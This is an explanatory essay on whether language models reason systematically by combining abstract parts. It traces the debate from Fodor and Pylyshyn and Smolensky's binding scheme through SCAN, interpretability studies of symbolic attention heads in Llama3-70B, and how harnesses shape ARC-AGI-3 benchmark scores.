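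Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do and lose finer distinctions. Part of their evidence is that the models' clusters scored better than human categories on one measure. But that measure favors clusters whose members lie close together in the model's own space, and the clustering method is designed to produce such clusters, while the human categories were not formed that way.

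The low correlations may also have a simpler explanation. The similarity between two word vectors depends on much besides typicality, including how people use the words, and writers seldom need to mention that a robin is a bird. The vectors for "robin" and "bird" may therefore be a poor place to look for typicality, which the model may represent elsewhere. A model might still rank birds sensibly by typicality if asked. Sparse autoencoders would allow a more direct comparison. If a model has a feature for birds, researchers could check whether it activates more strongly for robins than for penguins, or equally for both.

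## Whether language models reason by combining abstract parts

A language model might have perfect features for robins, cats and chasing and still confuse "the robin chased the cat" with "the cat chased the robin", because both sentences activate the same three features. To reason about who did what, the model must also represent which animal did the chasing.

### John, Mary and four numbers

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used this problem to argue that neural networks are poor models of the mind. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, a property Fodor and Pylyshyn called systematicity. They explained it by proposing that the mind builds thoughts out of symbols, much as speakers build sentences out of words. A mind with symbols for John, Mary and loving, and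 a rule for combining them, can form both thoughts.

Researchers could train a network to represent both thoughts, but they could just as easily train it to represent only one. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could explain why the two abilities occur together only by implementing a symbol system, and that the explanation would then come from the symbols.

Paul Smolensky replied in 1990 that a network can bind things to roles without giving each of them its own unit. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 2) and the pattern for Mary is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom. Smolensky's method gives each role a pattern too, say (1, 1) for the lover and (1, −1) for the beloved. It then multiplies each number in a person's pattern by each number in the role's pattern, and adds up the results:

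| Step | Activity of the four units |
|---|---|
| John as lover | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Mary as beloved | (3, −3, 1, −1) |
| "John loves Mary" (the sum) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| "Mary loves John", built the same way | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

To recover the lover from "John loves Mary", a later part of the network multiplies each half of the list by the corresponding number in the lover's pattern, adds the products and halves the total. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which is John's pattern. The same steps with the beloved's pattern give 3 and 1, which is Mary's. None of the four units stands for John alone or for the lover alone, and the method works even for a person who has never filled that role before. But it needs many units, such as 1,000 when each person's pattern has 100 numbers and each role's has 10.

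Smolensky showed that a network can be systematic, but he left open whether a network that starts with random weights will become systematic by learning from examples. Later researchers tested this by experiment.

### Learning to jump

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent networks to turn commands into actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. Their artificial language, SCAN, has about 20,900 commands. After training on a random 80% of them, the best network translated over 99% of the rest correctly.

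The networks did much worse when Lake and Baroni held back particular kinds of command from training. In one test, the training commands used the other verbs in many combinations but "jump" only by itself. The best network then got about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. When they held back "turn left" instead, it got about 90% right, probably because its training included left turns in other commands, such as "walk left". Networks trained only on commands with short outputs got at most 21% of those with longer outputs right.

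Five years later, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer could pass some of these tests after a different kind of training. They first tested 25 people on an invented language in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. The participants had to work out the meanings from 14 examples and got 81% of the new phrases right.

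The network practised on 100,000 such languages, each with its own word meanings. Memorising that "dax" means red was therefore useless, and the network had to use the examples that came with each problem. It scored 82% on the human test. It also made mistakes like people's, but this is less impressive because its training included typical human errors. On SCAN, a network trained with reshuffled word meanings got over 99% of the "jump" commands right, but it still failed on commands that needed longer outputs than it had practised.

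So an ordinary network can learn to be systematic, at least when its training rewards exactly that. The text that chatbots learn from doesn't reshuffle the meanings of words in this way, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they learn the same skill.

### From words to roles and back

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such a skill inside Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. (A different group derived the law for the abstraction score.) Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and a third to finish. The rule was either ABA, as in "cup rope cup", or ABB, as in "cup rope rope". After "cup rope cup" and "tin moss tin", the correct word to follow "lamp sand" is "lamp". The researchers chose the words at random, so associations between them couldn't help. The model got 95% right.

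Their explanation involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from each earlier position. It then copies information, called the value, mostly from the positions that match best. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, look back from the third word of an example to the earlier word that matches it. They copy that word's position in the example and largely ignore which word it is. The second "cup" in "cup rope cup" therefore gets the label "same as the first", or A.
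2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, operate at the end of the prompt. They look at the third word of each complete example, find the label A both times, and predict another A.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example and copy it, which raises the score for "lamp".

To test this, the researchers recorded a head's output on one prompt and inserted it while the model processed another, a technique called patching. For example, "cup rope cup" and "rope cup cup" end in the same word, but that word has role A in the first prompt and role B in the second. If a head passes on the role, moving its output from the second prompt to the first should shift the model from "lamp" towards "sand". The researchers measured the effect as the change in the gap between the two words' scores. If "sand" starts 5 points behind "lamp" and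 ends 2 points ahead, the effect is 7.

The effects appeared where the explanation predicts. Patching had an effect in early layers at the third word of each example, and then in middle layers at the end of the prompt. In another test, the two prompts followed the same rule but had the last two words swapped, so only the words differed. In that test, the effect appeared in later layers, where the retrieval heads are.

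Yang and colleagues also found that as they switched off the highest-ranked heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they switched off low-ranked heads from the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the heads before the probability fell as far.

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which continue a sequence of words that has appeared before. The scores that identify the two kinds have a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction heads overlap heavily with the heads that produce function vectors, which are compact summaries of the task in a prompt (correlation 0.82).

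These experiments are good evidence that a large language model can apply a rule to roles instead of particular words. The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carried some information about the words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why a model's reasoning depends partly on the topic, as people's does.

The evidence is also narrow, since the first version of the paper covers one model and two rules, and the patching used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. Yang and colleagues call the heads sufficient because patching them changes the answer in the expected way. But the rest of the model was running normally during the patching, so the heads may depend on other parts of it.

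The result gives some support to both sides of the old debate. Nobody built symbols into the model, which counts against the view that abstract reasoning requires innate symbols. But the model seems to solve the problem by developing something like symbols, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected.

### When networks learn the rule

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) examines what makes a network develop such a mechanism. Webb also worked on the Llama study, so the two studies aren't independent. Li and Webb trained transformers the size of GPT-2 small on similar problems with a single example. The networks developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two kinds. They applied the rule by gradually rotating their activity at the end of the prompt, which put the right word in position to become the output.

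To measure how abstract a network's version of the rule was, the researchers averaged its activity at the third word separately over ABA and ABB prompts. The difference between the two averages is a concept direction for the rule. They then shifted the activity along this direction on prompts with other words and measured the flip rate, the share of prompts on which the network switched to the answer that the other rule would give.

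| What varied | Least variety | Flip rate | Most variety | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | near 100% |
| Rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words tied to one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

Some of these comparisons are harder to interpret than others. The networks with very few training examples didn't learn to solve new problems at all, so their low flip rate is unsurprising. The ten rules also used longer patterns, such as ABCBA, so pattern length changed along with the number of rules.

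In the last row, every word was tied to one role, with half of the words appearing only as A in training and the other half only as B. A network could then identify the rule from the third word without comparing it with the others. All of these networks did almost perfectly on ordinary test problems, but those with a 100-word vocabulary failed when the researchers swapped the words' roles. Networks with larger vocabularies also passed with the roles swapped, perhaps because learning the roles of thousands of separate words is harder than learning to compare them.

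Some networks with small vocabularies first found a solution with a low flip rate and developed the abstract solution only after much more training. This resembles grokking, and it happened without weight decay.

The network's design mattered much less. A plain network with no attention, which received all the words at once, reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. The three kinds of head are evidently only one way to solve the task, but nobody yet knows how the plain network represents the roles.

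Li and Webb found a similar pattern in a task closer to John and Mary. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network must answer "tall". Earlier work had found that language models add the same abstract tag to a person and to that person's attribute, which is a simpler form of binding than Smolensky's multiplication. The small networks seemed to use such tags too. Tying words to roles reduced the flip rate for the tags from 100% to 44%.

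### Using the result of one step in the next

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The sentence never mentioned Texas, but features for Texas became active inside the model before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore identified the state first and used it to find the capital, and this second step still worked when the state was changed. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas, so the model was reasoning in steps and using a learned association at the same time.

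*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general way to look for such intermediate results. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the paper's tool, the Jacobian lens. The lens measures how a pattern of activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places these concepts in a band of intermediate layers.

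Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model can report these concepts, reason with them and use them flexibly, while most of its other processing is automatic. This fits the Texas example, where an unspoken concept was an intermediate step between the question and the answer. But as with the classifiers described earlier, finding a concept with the lens doesn't show that the model used it. Showing that requires an intervention like the swap of Texas for California. The lens may also miss abstract roles like A and B, which don't correspond to obvious words.

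### The case for many narrow tricks

Some researchers think that language models rely mainly on many narrow rules of thumb. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama models did arithmetic with many units that each responded to a simple pattern. One unit might respond when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when a number ends in a particular digit. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

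This doesn't clearly count against combining parts, though. Suppose one unit raises the score of every answer between 90 and 99, and another raises the score of every answer that ends in 5. Only 95 gets both boosts. Neither unit can add, but each responds to an abstract property of the answer, and together they give the right answer, even for a sum the model has never seen. However, such a system works only on problems that its rules of thumb cover.

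Researchers test for this weakness by making familiar problems harder. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed as the number of discs grew, even when the prompt supplied the method. Alex Lawsen argued in a reply that the largest versions need more moves than a model has room to write, and that models did well when he asked for a program that would produce the moves. He also pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lack of space explains the failures on the largest towers better than those on mid-sized ones, since ten discs need only 1,023 moves. Writing a program also tests a different ability from carrying out a long procedure without error.

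Unfamiliar games test more directly whether a model can combine what it has learned. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small turn-based games whose rules and goals players must discover. The foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looked at 160 recorded attempts by the two models. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes some of the failures. In one game, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to combine them by turning the container first and then pouring. In a different game, GPT-5.5 mistook the arrangement of shapes for the familiar arcade game *Breakout* and played accordingly.

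Later models scored far better, but some of the same weakness remained. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on a private set of puzzle games, the model stated the hidden rules of one game, which used common mechanics, before making a move. On another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who made the test, thinks the pattern fits training on data from this kind of game. One game is weak evidence, but the heuristics view predicts this sort of result.

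### Why a score doesn't reveal the mechanism

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% by September with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so 62.7% doesn't mean that Astra solved 62.7% of the games.

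Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. A second harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning setting turned off, 34 points more than in the standard harness at full effort.

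By November, ARC Prize listed higher scores for newer models, with GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list doesn't state which harness was used, but these scores are probably not comparable with the 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with the second kind of harness, and that with the standard one it scored 70.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. The standard scores come from a small news site and need confirmation from ARC Prize.

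These results are strong evidence that language models can cope with new games, but much weaker evidence about how they do it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without the harness and 95.4% with it. The second figure is self-reported, and the researchers reran games with low scores and kept the better result. The program did some of the combining, so the network's internal activity doesn't fully explain the higher score.

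The same problem occurs in Li and Webb's small networks, even without a harness. Ordinary test problems couldn't distinguish networks that compared the words from networks that had memorised the words' roles.

ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models", with logical rules and its own shorthand for keeping track of the game. This is evidence that Astra combines abstract parts, but those parts are in the text it writes. A person can likewise do long multiplication on paper without holding it all in mind. The report doesn't show whether Astra's internal activity contains anything like the roles found in Llama3-70B. Yang and colleagues could answer that question for Llama because Meta publishes the model's weights, but OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's.
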